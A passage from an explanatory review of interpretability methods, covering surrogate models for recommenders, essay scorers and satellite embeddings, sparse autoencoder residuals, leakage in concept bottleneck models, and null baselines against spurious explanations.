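The shadow model is more complicated than the recommender, and only its inputs are readable. To explain a single rating, Datta and colleagues replaced one feature at a time with its value from a randomly drawn film and recorded the average change in stars. Like shuffling, this can create combinations of features that no film could have. They found that usually only a few features had much influence on a rating. A high rating for *Star Trek*, for instance, might depend on the science-fiction genre and keywords about action in space.

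To check whether such explanations find the real reasons, the researchers simulated users whose preferences depended only on known features. They trained a recommender on the simulated ratings, built the shadow model, and scored how well the influential features matched each user's preferences. In the simplest set-up, with three types of user, the average score was 0.75 for the true preferences, 0.51 for partly randomised ones and 0 for random ones.

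The scores were much lower in harder set-ups. With eight types of user and preferences drawn from 40 features, an eight-dimensional recommender gave scores of 0.40 for the true preferences and 0.30 for the partly randomised ones. A three-dimensional recommender gave 0.26 and 0.20. The method clearly recovers some information about the users, but it often can't distinguish a user's exact preferences from similar ones.

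The recommender seems to cause some of these errors. When Datta and colleagues built the film and user vectors by hand to encode the preferences directly, the method recovered the preferences perfectly. So an explanation can be right about why the recommender gave a rating but wrong about what the user likes. The simulation also favoured the method in that every preference matched an available feature, whereas real users may care about things that IMDB doesn't record.

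### Imitating an essay scorer

A surrogate can also skip the embedding and predict the downstream model's output directly. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this for models that grade school essays. They trained six versions of DeBERTa, a text model, to predict human scores, one for each combination of three writing tasks and two traits. The traits were Expression and Conventions (grammar, punctuation and usage), and each task had about 12,700 essays.

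They then tried to reproduce each model's scores from 61 readable features, such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation errors. The table shows the four methods and the range of R² across the six models.

| Method | What it uses | R² with the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-based | Averages of the features in six groups chosen in advance, such as cohesion and grammar | 0.33–0.57 |
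| Clusters | Averages of the features in three to ten groups based on their correlations | 0.26–0.55 |
| Factor analysis | Up to eight weighted combinations of features | 0.43–0.86 |
| Random forest | All 61 features, with curves and interactions | 0.81–0.95 |

The theory-based version is the easiest to read because it has six named scores with one weight each, but it leaves at least 43% of the variation in the model's scores unexplained. The random forest is far more faithful, but its 100 trees are too many for a person to read. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features, to find which features the forest relied on.

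Only the forest's R² comes from held-out essays. This hardly affects the comparison with the theory-based version, because a regression with six inputs can't overfit 12,700 essays by much. The study's bigger omission is a linear regression on all 61 features, which would show whether the simpler methods lose accuracy because they average features together or because they allow only straight-line relationships. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't tell which.

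Averaging may have been especially harmful in the clusters. The clustering groups strongly correlated features whether the correlation is positive or negative, and the paper doesn't mention reversing the sign of one feature in a negatively correlated pair before averaging. If two standardised features have a correlation of −0.9, averaging them would cancel out most of the information, leaving a variance of only 0.05, compared with 0.95 for a correlation of +0.9.

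Even the forest leaves between 5% and 19% of the variance unexplained. At an R² of 0.81, its typical error is 44% (√0.19) of the standard deviation of the model's scores, which could matter for an individual pupil. The surrogate imitates only the final score, so it doesn't explain anything else that DeBERTa's internal vectors contain.

### A gap between the explanation and the rubric

The forest surrogates relied heavily on the same features for both traits. The most important feature in all six cases was "cohesion strength", which despite its name also depends on the number of sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe compared the 15 most important features with the official scoring rubrics. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance among these 15 for Expression, but 12% to 18% for Conventions.

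The paper gives three possible reasons for the low figure. The Conventions models may use general signs of good writing instead of grammar. The grammar features may be too crude, since they rely on simple rules, such as looking for a space before a full stop. Or the list that matches features to the rubric, which one researcher drew up, may be incomplete.

If better measures of spelling and grammar predicted the remainder (the difference between DeBERTa's scores and the forest's), the original features must have missed something DeBERTa responds to. If they didn't, the first explanation would become more plausible, though an essay's general quality and its grammar may be so closely related that the forest had already captured both.

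### Matching the model or predicting the truth

A surrogate can match a model closely and still be poor at the model's task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures how well a linear formula can imitate a network. If $f$ is the network's output and $g$ is the linear formula closest to it, the linearity score is

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

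This score is an R² computed against the network's predictions instead of the true values. For a network that learned the wavy curve $x\sin x$, the score was −0.01, even though the network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network well. But the surrogate predicted the true costs less accurately, with an R² of 0.67 compared with the network's 0.87. An ordinary linear regression trained on the true costs reached 0.78.

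The regression predictably beat the surrogate, since both are linear and no linear formula can fit the true costs better than regression on the data used to fit it. The size of the gap is more informative. The network's typical error is √0.13, or 0.36 standard deviations. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the true costs do, the surrogate typically differs from the network by √0.08, or 0.28. In the worst case, these errors add up to 0.64, which would mean an R² of only 0.59. A surrogate with a linearity score of 0.92 can therefore lose all of the network's advantage over a simple regression, and even predict worse than the regression.

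An auditor who wants to know why an insurer's network quoted a price should use the surrogate that matches the network, including its mistakes, but a researcher studying what drives medical costs should compare the surrogate with the actual costs.

Two models can be similarly accurate and still make different predictions. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*, Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026) predicted the number of species of certain soil fungi from about 12,000 samples in Europe and Asia. The R² was 0.535 with satellite embeddings from a model called Tessera and 0.517 with climate variables instead. They trained a new model for each set of inputs and compared both models' predictions with the fungal data, but not with each other. Measuring downstream agreement would mean predicting the embeddings from climate, feeding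 those predicted embeddings to the model trained on the real ones, and comparing its outputs for the two at each site.

### Ten components and 58.6% of the variance

Young and colleagues also looked for readable features in the Tessera embeddings, which have 128 numbers for each ten-metre pixel. They correlated the first ten principal components with dozens of climate, soil and terrain variables. The table gives the closest variable for each component.

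| Component | Closest variable | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soil density near the surface | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Change in soil density with depth | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Temperature in the coldest quarter | −0.78 | 0.61 |
| 4 | Soil pH | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 5 | Elevation | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Change in sand content with depth | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 7 | Average solar radiation | 0.48 | 0.23 |
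| 8 | Rainfall in the warmest quarter | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| 9 | Soil organic carbon | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 10 | Seasonal variation in solar radiation | −0.26 | 0.07 |

The ten components account for 58.6% of the embedding's variance, but not all of that variance has a readable description. Young and colleagues call components 6, 9 and 10 uninterpretable with these variables. Each of those three accounts for at least 2.3% of the variance, so the other seven account for at most about 52%.

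Even those seven have only rough labels. A surrogate that uses one variable per component recovers less than 20% of the variance. This figure is the sum of each component's share of the variance multiplied by its squared correlation with its variable. A regression on all the variables together would recover more, since temperature, soil and elevation can each explain a different part of the same component.

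Some of the labels are also less reliable than others. When Young and colleagues repeated the analysis on random halves of the data, the correlations for components 1, 2, 3 and 5 stayed almost the same, but those for components 6, 7 and 8 changed noticeably. These three have similar variances, so small changes in the data can rotate them into one another.

The fungi model uses a nonlinear compression of the embeddings from a small patch of pixels rather than these components directly, so the table can't show which features matter to its predictions. Winter temperature has the clearest label, but the model might depend more on something in the unexplained part of the embeddings.

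### What the remainder might be

A large remainder can have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

The part of the embedding that the features don't explain may be noise. Tessera picks 40 dates at random from each satellite's record for the year, so processing the same pixel twice gives slightly different embeddings. Half the average squared difference between two runs estimates the variance of this noise. If the unexplained variance is no larger than that, there is nothing left to explain. This test doesn't apply to the many models that always give the same embedding for the same input.

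The explanation may be missing a readable feature. To check, researchers can train decoding probes to predict other features from the remainder, or look for something that inputs with similar remainders have in common. For example, if the soil samples from each type of forest had similar remainders, forest type would be an obvious feature to add.

The features may be right but have a nonlinear relationship with the embedding. A dimension that is high at moderate temperatures and low at both extremes could have no correlation with temperature. Refitting with a more flexible model, such as a random forest, tests for this. If recovery on held-out data rises without new features, the first surrogate was too simple to capture the relationship. Nonlinearity is probably part of why decision trees did better than linear regressions in the film recommender.

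Finally, the method may be unable to express what the embedding holds. A sparse autoencoder describes each vector with a few directions, which works badly when variation is spread evenly over many. For example, if a vector has 1,000 independent, normally distributed entries with equal variance, the ten largest hold only about 8.5% of its squared length on average. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves more generally that if the number of active features stays fixed while variation is spread evenly over more and more directions, the share of it they recover shrinks towards zero. The method can still easily recover a single strong feature, so its output may look like a clean explanation.

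### The errors of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have studied the remainder most closely for sparse autoencoders. Engels and colleagues, who call it "dark matter", examined autoencoders for the inner vectors of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), using about 247,000 vectors.

For each autoencoder, they trained a linear regression to predict the remainder from the original vector. If the autoencoder's only failure is not learning $z_3$, the remainder is $z_3$ itself, and the regression predicts it perfectly. If it activates the wrong features for some inputs, the remainder's direction varies between inputs, and no single linear formula will fit. On held-out data, the R² ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the model, the layer and the autoencoder. The size of the remainder was easier to predict, with an R² of 70% to 95%.

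The linear part shrank as the autoencoders got larger, which suggests that it contains features that larger autoencoders learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active features didn't change. Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one for the nonlinear part did slightly worse on both measures. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and automatic tests rated its features as about five percentage points less interpretable.

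Some of the nonlinear part of the remainder may come from the autoencoder and not from the language model. The reconstruction alone predicts about half of this part, although Engels and colleagues note that this partly follows from defining the remainder as the original vector minus the reconstruction. A remainder can therefore contain errors the reconstruction introduced as well as things it left out.

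Leaving out either part makes the downstream model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the language model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. In the verb study of Gemma-2 2B, removing the remainders from the model's main pathway did much more damage than removing them from other components. The remainder seems to contain information about the specific sentence, because swapping in the remainder from a sentence that needed the other verb form pushed the model towards that form. The damage therefore may not come only from giving the model unusual vectors.

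The size of the remainder is also a poor guide to whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, testing whether the combined effects of individual features explain what the model does. Across three tasks, the share of variance an autoencoder left unexplained correlated with errors about the direction of an effect at between −0.11 and −0.01. A score based on the feature effects correlated with these errors at between 0.27 and 0.43.

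Those results concern the inner layers of language models. For embeddings of images and captions, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that autoencoders left a residual about twice as large for DINOv2-base, an image model, as for BGE-base, a text model. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 reduced the residual by only about a quarter for both models.

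### When the data change

A surrogate that passes the replacement test on one kind of data may fail on another. Eshbaugh tested this on California house prices by training a network and its linear surrogate on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then applying both to the poorest 10% and the richest 10%.

| Areas | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
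| Poorest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In the poorest areas, the surrogate matched the network much less well, as measured by R². Part of the drop may be because R² compares errors with the variation in the network's predictions, which may be smaller there. In the richest areas, the surrogate matched the network as well as before, but it now predicted prices better than the network did. The linearity score did not show that the network had become unreliable.

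In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found similar failures in small transformers. They trained the networks to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network finds which earlier bracket needs closing by comparing vectors of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues replaced these vectors with their projections onto a few strong directions, using a method closely related to principal component analysis, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

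With only four directions, the simplified network gave almost exactly the same answers as the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. The strongest directions seemed to capture coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which may be enough for simple sequences but not for harder ones.

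A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. The original network spreads its attention over several earlier brackets, and Friedman and colleagues forced it to attend only to the highest-scoring one. The simplified network matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but slightly outperformed it on sequences nested more than ten deep. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

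Friedman and colleagues repeated the first test on networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks had learned from Java, and the simplified versions matched them better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for tasks that need precise copying. When they simplified one component that helps to repeat earlier words, the simplified and original networks agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The match was not clearly worse on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

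Friedman and colleagues chose the directions using training data alone, which could be part of the problem. Including more varied inputs might help, but not with a feature that has little variance on every kind of input yet matters for the difficult ones, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

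## Feature values that carry more than their names say

When a model computes the feature values, they may contain information that the features' names don't describe, and a surrogate can pass the replacement test by using that information. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an input and then predict the answer from those concepts alone.

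*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of grading arthritis from X-rays. One network, $g$, takes the X-ray $x$ and scores concepts such as "bone spurs", often between 0 and 1. Another network, $f$, receives only these scores and predicts the severity:

$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

If the model wrongly predicts bone spurs, a doctor can set that score to 0 and see how the grade changes. These models made about as few errors as ordinary networks, so using readable concepts seemed to reduce accuracy very little.

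### Two birds with wings

Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell sparrows from gulls, and its only concept is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the true concept is no help, and the model should be right half the time. But say that $g$ gives a sparrow 0.93 and a gull 0.97, perhaps because the gull's wings fill more of the picture. The final classifier can then compute

$$100 \times \text{score} - 95,$$

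which is −2 for the sparrow and +2 for the gull. If other sparrows and gulls get similar scores, it will be right every time. A user who asks for an explanation will see "has wings: yes" for both birds. Rounding the scores to yes or no turns both into 1, and accuracy drops to 50%.

This can happen even if $g$ was never trained on species. A score usually depends on how far an input is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it retains some information about where the input lies.

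### Accurate answers from irrelevant concepts

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. Their concepts were "is 4" and "is 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no". They trained one network to score each image on the two concepts, then trained a second to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The scores had preserved much of the images' first principal component, which alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

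Concepts don't need a meaning to be informative. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues created each concept by splitting the space of images in two at random and labelling one side "true". With 100 of these concepts, the predicted scores gave 92% accuracy in telling odd digits from even ones. The yes/no labels gave 78%, so a large set of such concepts can be informative even without decimal scores.

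Leakage can be worse when researchers train both networks together, because $g$ can then learn to pass on whatever helps $f$. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee X-rays from a single concept. Across ten concepts, the typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 grades, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor that received the true value of the same concept.

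*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) measured how rounding affects accuracy on tasks with two possible answers. The final classifier gave each input the most common answer among the three inputs with the most similar scores.

| Data | Original scores | Rounded scores | Average of rounded votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points whose concept is irrelevant to the answer | 0.856 | 0.495 | 0.497 |
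| Points that all lack the concept | 0.981 | 0.474 | 0.487 |
| Odd or even, with the two named digits removed | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.502 |
| Odd or even, with all digits present | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| Points whose concept is ambiguous for one answer only | 0.997 | 0.519 | 0.952 |

In the fourth row, the two named digits, one odd and one even, make up about a fifth of the images. Someone who recognised only those two and guessed the rest would be right 60% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy after rounding.

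The last row shows that rounding can also destroy information a person would accept. One answer applies only to points whose concept is unclear, so the model's uncertainty about the concept is a legitimate clue. To preserve that uncertainty, Lockhart and colleagues ran the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded results. This restored most of the accuracy in the last row without raising accuracy on the irrelevant concepts.

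### Two kinds of leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage using mutual information ($I$), the reduction in uncertainty that Nolasco and colleagues used to measure how informative acoustic features are. Let $c_i$ be a true concept, $\hat c_i$ its predicted score and $y$ the answer.

- Concepts-task leakage means that a score gives more information about the answer than the true concept does: $I(\hat c_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$.
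- Interconcept leakage means that two scores give more information about each other than the true concepts do: $I(\hat c_i; \hat c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$.

To measure concepts-task leakage, they divide the excess information by the total uncertainty about the answer, count negative values as zero, and average over concepts. If sparrows and gulls are equally common, the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing that the bird has wings gives no information about which it is, but the score for "has wings" gives the full bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

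One of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments seems to involve both kinds. They generated three independent yes/no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. With only two of the concepts, the answer is certain when they agree and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" when they differ, so no classifier can exceed 75% accuracy. A model trained on those two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept scores also gave some information about the missing third concept, although the concepts themselves were independent of it.

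Checking one score at a time can miss leakage, however. Suppose the scores for "has wings" and "has a beak" are each either 0.93 or 0.97, and they match for sparrows but differ for gulls. If all four combinations are equally common, neither score is informative alone, but together they identify the species. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that would catch this:

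$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

$H(y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once all the true concepts are known, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains once the scores are also known. Like the definition of concepts-task leakage, this measure wrongly counts legitimate uncertainty, such as that in the last row of the table, as leakage.

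Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts plus the scores. On synthetic data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers put less extra information into the scores. A few estimates were negative, which the real quantity can't be, so small values aren't reliable.

### Leakage in models that look perfect

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of coloured shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the answers perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted scores with the true concepts, one model still matched a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The second model was trained the same way as the first, except that its training put a tenth as much weight on getting the concepts right.

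Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with this kind of loss at between 0.49 and 0.84. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed some of the relevant concepts, and in 7 of 9 when the final classifier was linear but the true rule was not. The second result matters because people often choose a linear classifier to make the final step readable, and the complexity may then move into the concept scores.

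In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark in which they know every true concept. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by features such as foot shape. The table gives a standard bottleneck model's accuracy with each of five concept sets, before and after the researchers replaced uncertain scores with the true values.

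| Concept set | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts an annotator would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the three automated sets, true information lowered the model's accuracy. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding corrected no errors, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the models had relied on leakage.

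The models depended on the decimals, but part of the drop could come from giving a classifier zeros and ones after training it on decimals. Retraining the classifier on rounded scores would show how much information the rounding removed. Lockhart and colleagues' comparison avoids this mismatch because their nearest-neighbour classifier compares rounded scores only with other rounded scores.

### Whether leakage voids the explanation

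Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade's score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the hidden information about spread, and the new recommendation could be wrong for reasons the doctor can't see.

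Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They therefore add a penalty that grows as a score moves away from a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the bird example, this would pull the scores for sparrows and gulls toward the same value, but a model with no other concepts could then no longer tell the birds apart.

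*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) takes the opposing view. It argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. It accepts that leakage can do harm but proposes two conditions under which leakage is benign. Let $C$ be the true concepts, $\bar C_i$ the part of the model's representation that changes when a user corrects concept $i$, and $R$ everything else that reaches the final classifier.

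- Sufficiency: $R$ contains all the information about the answer that the input has and the concepts lack, so $I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$.
- Localisation: given everything else in the representation, $\bar C_i$ adds as much information about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The two-bird model fails the sufficiency condition. Its only number is the score for "has wings", so setting it to 1 removes the information about species. If "has wings" were always exactly 1 and the model had another, unnamed number that was positive for gulls, both conditions would hold and accuracy would be 100%, but the named concept wouldn't affect any answer. The conditions are about accuracy and useful corrections, so they don't ensure that the named concepts explain much.

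Localisation also fails if $R$ repeats what a concept already provides. If the model had the concept "webbed feet" and the unnamed number still revealed the species, correcting the feet would add nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't measure either condition, because the quantities are hard to estimate. Instead, the paper adds a training term that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. It proves that minimising this term gives sufficiency, provided that corrections are already localised. The claim that networks will also learn localisation, because it is the simpler solution, is a hypothesis.

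The main experiment uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 available concepts. A model that also had 500 unnamed numbers and the new training term identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model with minimal leakage, and predicted the concepts about as well. Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to make corrections useless.

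The paper's evidence on interpretability is weaker. For each species, it compares the five largest weights in the two models' final classifiers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two minimal-leakage models trained from different random starts (4.5). But 500 small weights can together affect a species' score more than five large ones. If all the inputs were uncorrelated and had variance 1, five named concepts with weights of 2 would contribute 5 × 2² = 20 to the variance of the score. The 500 unnamed numbers, with weights of 0.3, would contribute 500 × 0.3² = 45, or 69% of the total, though none would be in the top five. Shuffling the unnamed numbers between birds would show how much the model depends on them.

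Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that if concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse the model's answer with the correct one. If the final classifier receives only accurate yes/no labels, those labels completely determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong, though they may not determine the bird's actual species.

In the robot benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues left some foot shapes out of training and tested a model that gives each concept a whole vector, which leaves plenty of room for leakage. A new probe could read the unfamiliar robots' foot shapes from these vectors with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90%, and the model itself made little use of the information. So leaked information can be present, as sufficiency requires, and still not help when the data change.

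The defence is fairly convincing for someone who needs accurate predictions and occasional corrections, especially if the extra information has its own unnamed channel. The named concepts are then openly a partial explanation, and the channel serves as the remainder. The defence doesn't work for a surrogate with extra information hidden in its named scores, because a user would mistake those scores for a full explanation.

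### Concept scores computed from an embedding

Many surrogates for existing embeddings have the same weakness. A common method scores an image on a concept by taking the dot product of its CLIP vector with the vector of a phrase, then trains a classifier on the scores. Parisini and colleagues point out that this is a bottleneck model whose concept network was trained before its classifier, much like the one in the digit experiment.

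The three-dimensional embedding of sound recordings, in which $z_3$ is pitch, shows how far this can go. Suppose someone scores each recording on "speech", "traffic" and "music", and the scores happen to be

$$s_1 = z_1 + z_3, \qquad s_2 = z_2 + z_3, \qquad s_3 = z_1 + z_2.$$

Then $(s_1 + s_2 - s_3)/2 = z_3$. A downstream model that depends only on pitch can be reproduced perfectly from three scores whose names don't mention pitch. The other dimensions can be reconstructed too, so recovery is 1. Any other names would have given the same result. In general, if the concepts' directions span the embedding space, their scores contain the whole embedding. For example, 512 suitable phrases are enough for a CLIP vector with 512 numbers.

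Sparse methods such as SpLiCE leave less room for this because they use only a few features for each input. But SpLiCE's weights are still decimals computed from the embedding, as are the strengths of a sparse autoencoder's features. A useful check is to round these values to "present" or "absent", refit any model that uses them, and measure how much of the score remains. Rounding doesn't remove all the extra information, because a detector's mistakes can carry some too. If a detector marked wings as absent only for penguins, that mistake would identify the species.

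Features measured independently of the embedding avoid this problem. A rain gauge reading isn't computed from the embedding, so it can't contain anything copied from it. The feature's value is then the same as the true concept in Makonnen and colleagues' formula, so the leakage is zero by definition. This applies to the film genres that Datta and colleagues' recommender took from a film database. It would apply less clearly to a land-cover map that a classifier had produced from the same satellite images as the embedding.

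A feature's name also has to match what the feature measures. In Hemenway and Wolfe's essay study, "cohesion strength" depended partly on the number of sentences, so a surrogate could use it as a proxy for length. Anyone can discover this by reading the feature's formula, but there is no readable formula for the decimals of a learned score.

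## Spurious explanations from chance, untrained networks and correlated features

Measuring features independently of the embedding prevents leakage, but it doesn't guarantee a true explanation. A regression on rain-gauge readings can still score well by chance, or because rainfall correlates with something else that the embedding encodes. An explanation is spurious if it would score just as well even if the embedding didn't encode the named features. To detect this, researchers compare the score with a null baseline, which is the score the same method gets when there is nothing to find. For example, they can replace the features with random numbers, or the network with an untrained one.

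### Fitting noise

Suppose someone uses 200 features, all random numbers, to predict one dimension of an embedding for 1,000 inputs. After subtracting the mean, the dimension's 1,000 values form a vector that can point in 999 independent directions. The regression reproduces whatever part of this vector lies in the 200 directions that the features span. Since those directions are arbitrary, the average score on the data used for fitting is

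$$R^2 \approx \frac{200}{999} \approx 0.20.$$

The same holds for every dimension, so the random features seem to recover 20% of the whole embedding. With 10,000 inputs they would seem to recover 2%.

Testing on held-out data reveals the problem, because the fitted weights only add noise to predictions for new inputs. If the features are normally distributed, the held-out R² is about −0.25. But the held-out score is unreliable if the held-out data influenced any choice. Someone who tries 50 sets of features and reports the best held-out score has used that data to select the winner, and needs a third set of data to score it fairly.

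The same applies to labels. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) had a language model write a rule for each of a network's weights from sample text, then scored each rule on that text and on text the language model hadn't seen. A random rule should score at most 0.5 on average, and the threshold for calling a weight interpretable was 0.75. Rules that had passed by luck fell back towards chance on the new text. Little of the apparent interpretability was stable in ordinary networks, which aren't trained to have few non-zero weights.

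### Choosing from many comparisons

Rahman compared AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions with 26 variables, which makes 1,664 pairs. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real relationship. If none of the pairs were related, about 5% of them, or 83, would still have a p-value below 0.05. Even then, with 100 independent places, the strongest of the 1,664 correlations would typically be about 0.35, which could easily be mistaken for a real relationship.

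The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here it becomes 0.05/1,664, or about 0.00003, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{1664},$$

and accepts the first $k$ findings. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

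Neither correction helps much with very large samples. With 12 million independent places, a correlation of 0.001 would have a p-value of about 0.0005 but would account for only a millionth of the variance. In samples this large, the size of the correlation matters much more than its p-value.

### Neighbours and repeated speakers

Places are rarely independent, and neither are recordings of the same person. Suppose a dataset has 50 recordings from each of 100 speakers, and someone tosses a coin to label each speaker "likes opera" or "doesn't". If the embedding identifies the speakers, a probe can learn each one's label. Splitting the recordings at random puts every speaker in both the training and the test data, so the probe may be right nearly every time. The embedding would then seem to encode a taste for opera, even though the probe's accuracy would drop to 50% on new speakers.

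Neighbouring fields cause the same problem, because a probe can identify the district and predict its typical rainfall. Researchers should therefore hold out whole speakers or districts, with districts large enough that most test places don't closely resemble any training place. Holding them out is impossible for some questions, such as Shen and colleagues' question about speaker identity, and the results then apply only to the speakers in the data.

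A permutation test builds the null baseline from the data. It shuffles a feature's values among the inputs, repeats the whole analysis, and does this $B$ times. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. In the opera example, the labels should be shuffled between speakers, because shuffling individual recordings would treat the data as 5,000 independent cases when there are only 100. If a dimension and a label are both constant for each speaker, a correlation has to exceed about 0.2 to be significant at the 5% level, but shuffling recordings would make a correlation of 0.03 look significant.

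A permutation test also has to refit the probe after each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested ways of using probes to detect whether a language model had trained on a benchmark's questions. In simulations with no effect to find, resampling the questions while keeping the same fitted probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

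A good shuffled baseline breaks only the link being tested. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations that draw a curve for each feature, showing how the prediction changes with the feature's value. Its null baseline shuffles the heights along each curve, which keeps the effects equally large but attaches them to the wrong values. For the method LIME, the shuffled explanations scored near zero instead of far below it, because LIME's curves are nearly flat and adding them up gives roughly the average prediction whatever their shape. The drop in score after shuffling therefore partly reflects the size of the original effects.

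### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) runs a similar experiment on a neural network. It gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights and averaged the word vectors for each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with the review's sentiment (p < 0.05), and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

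The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons and predicts that applying it would make the correlations disappear. The probe's result is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives each word its own fairly consistent vector, so the average over a sentence carries information about which words it contains. A probe can probably use this information, which is present without training the network, to learn that sentences with "awful" tend to be negative.

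The paper distinguishes four ways in which explanations fail. The examples in the table come from earlier sections, except for the last.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected comparisons | A dimension's label changes with the region sampled |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A linear surrogate for a curved relationship |
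| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Temperature and dew point, or their sum and difference |
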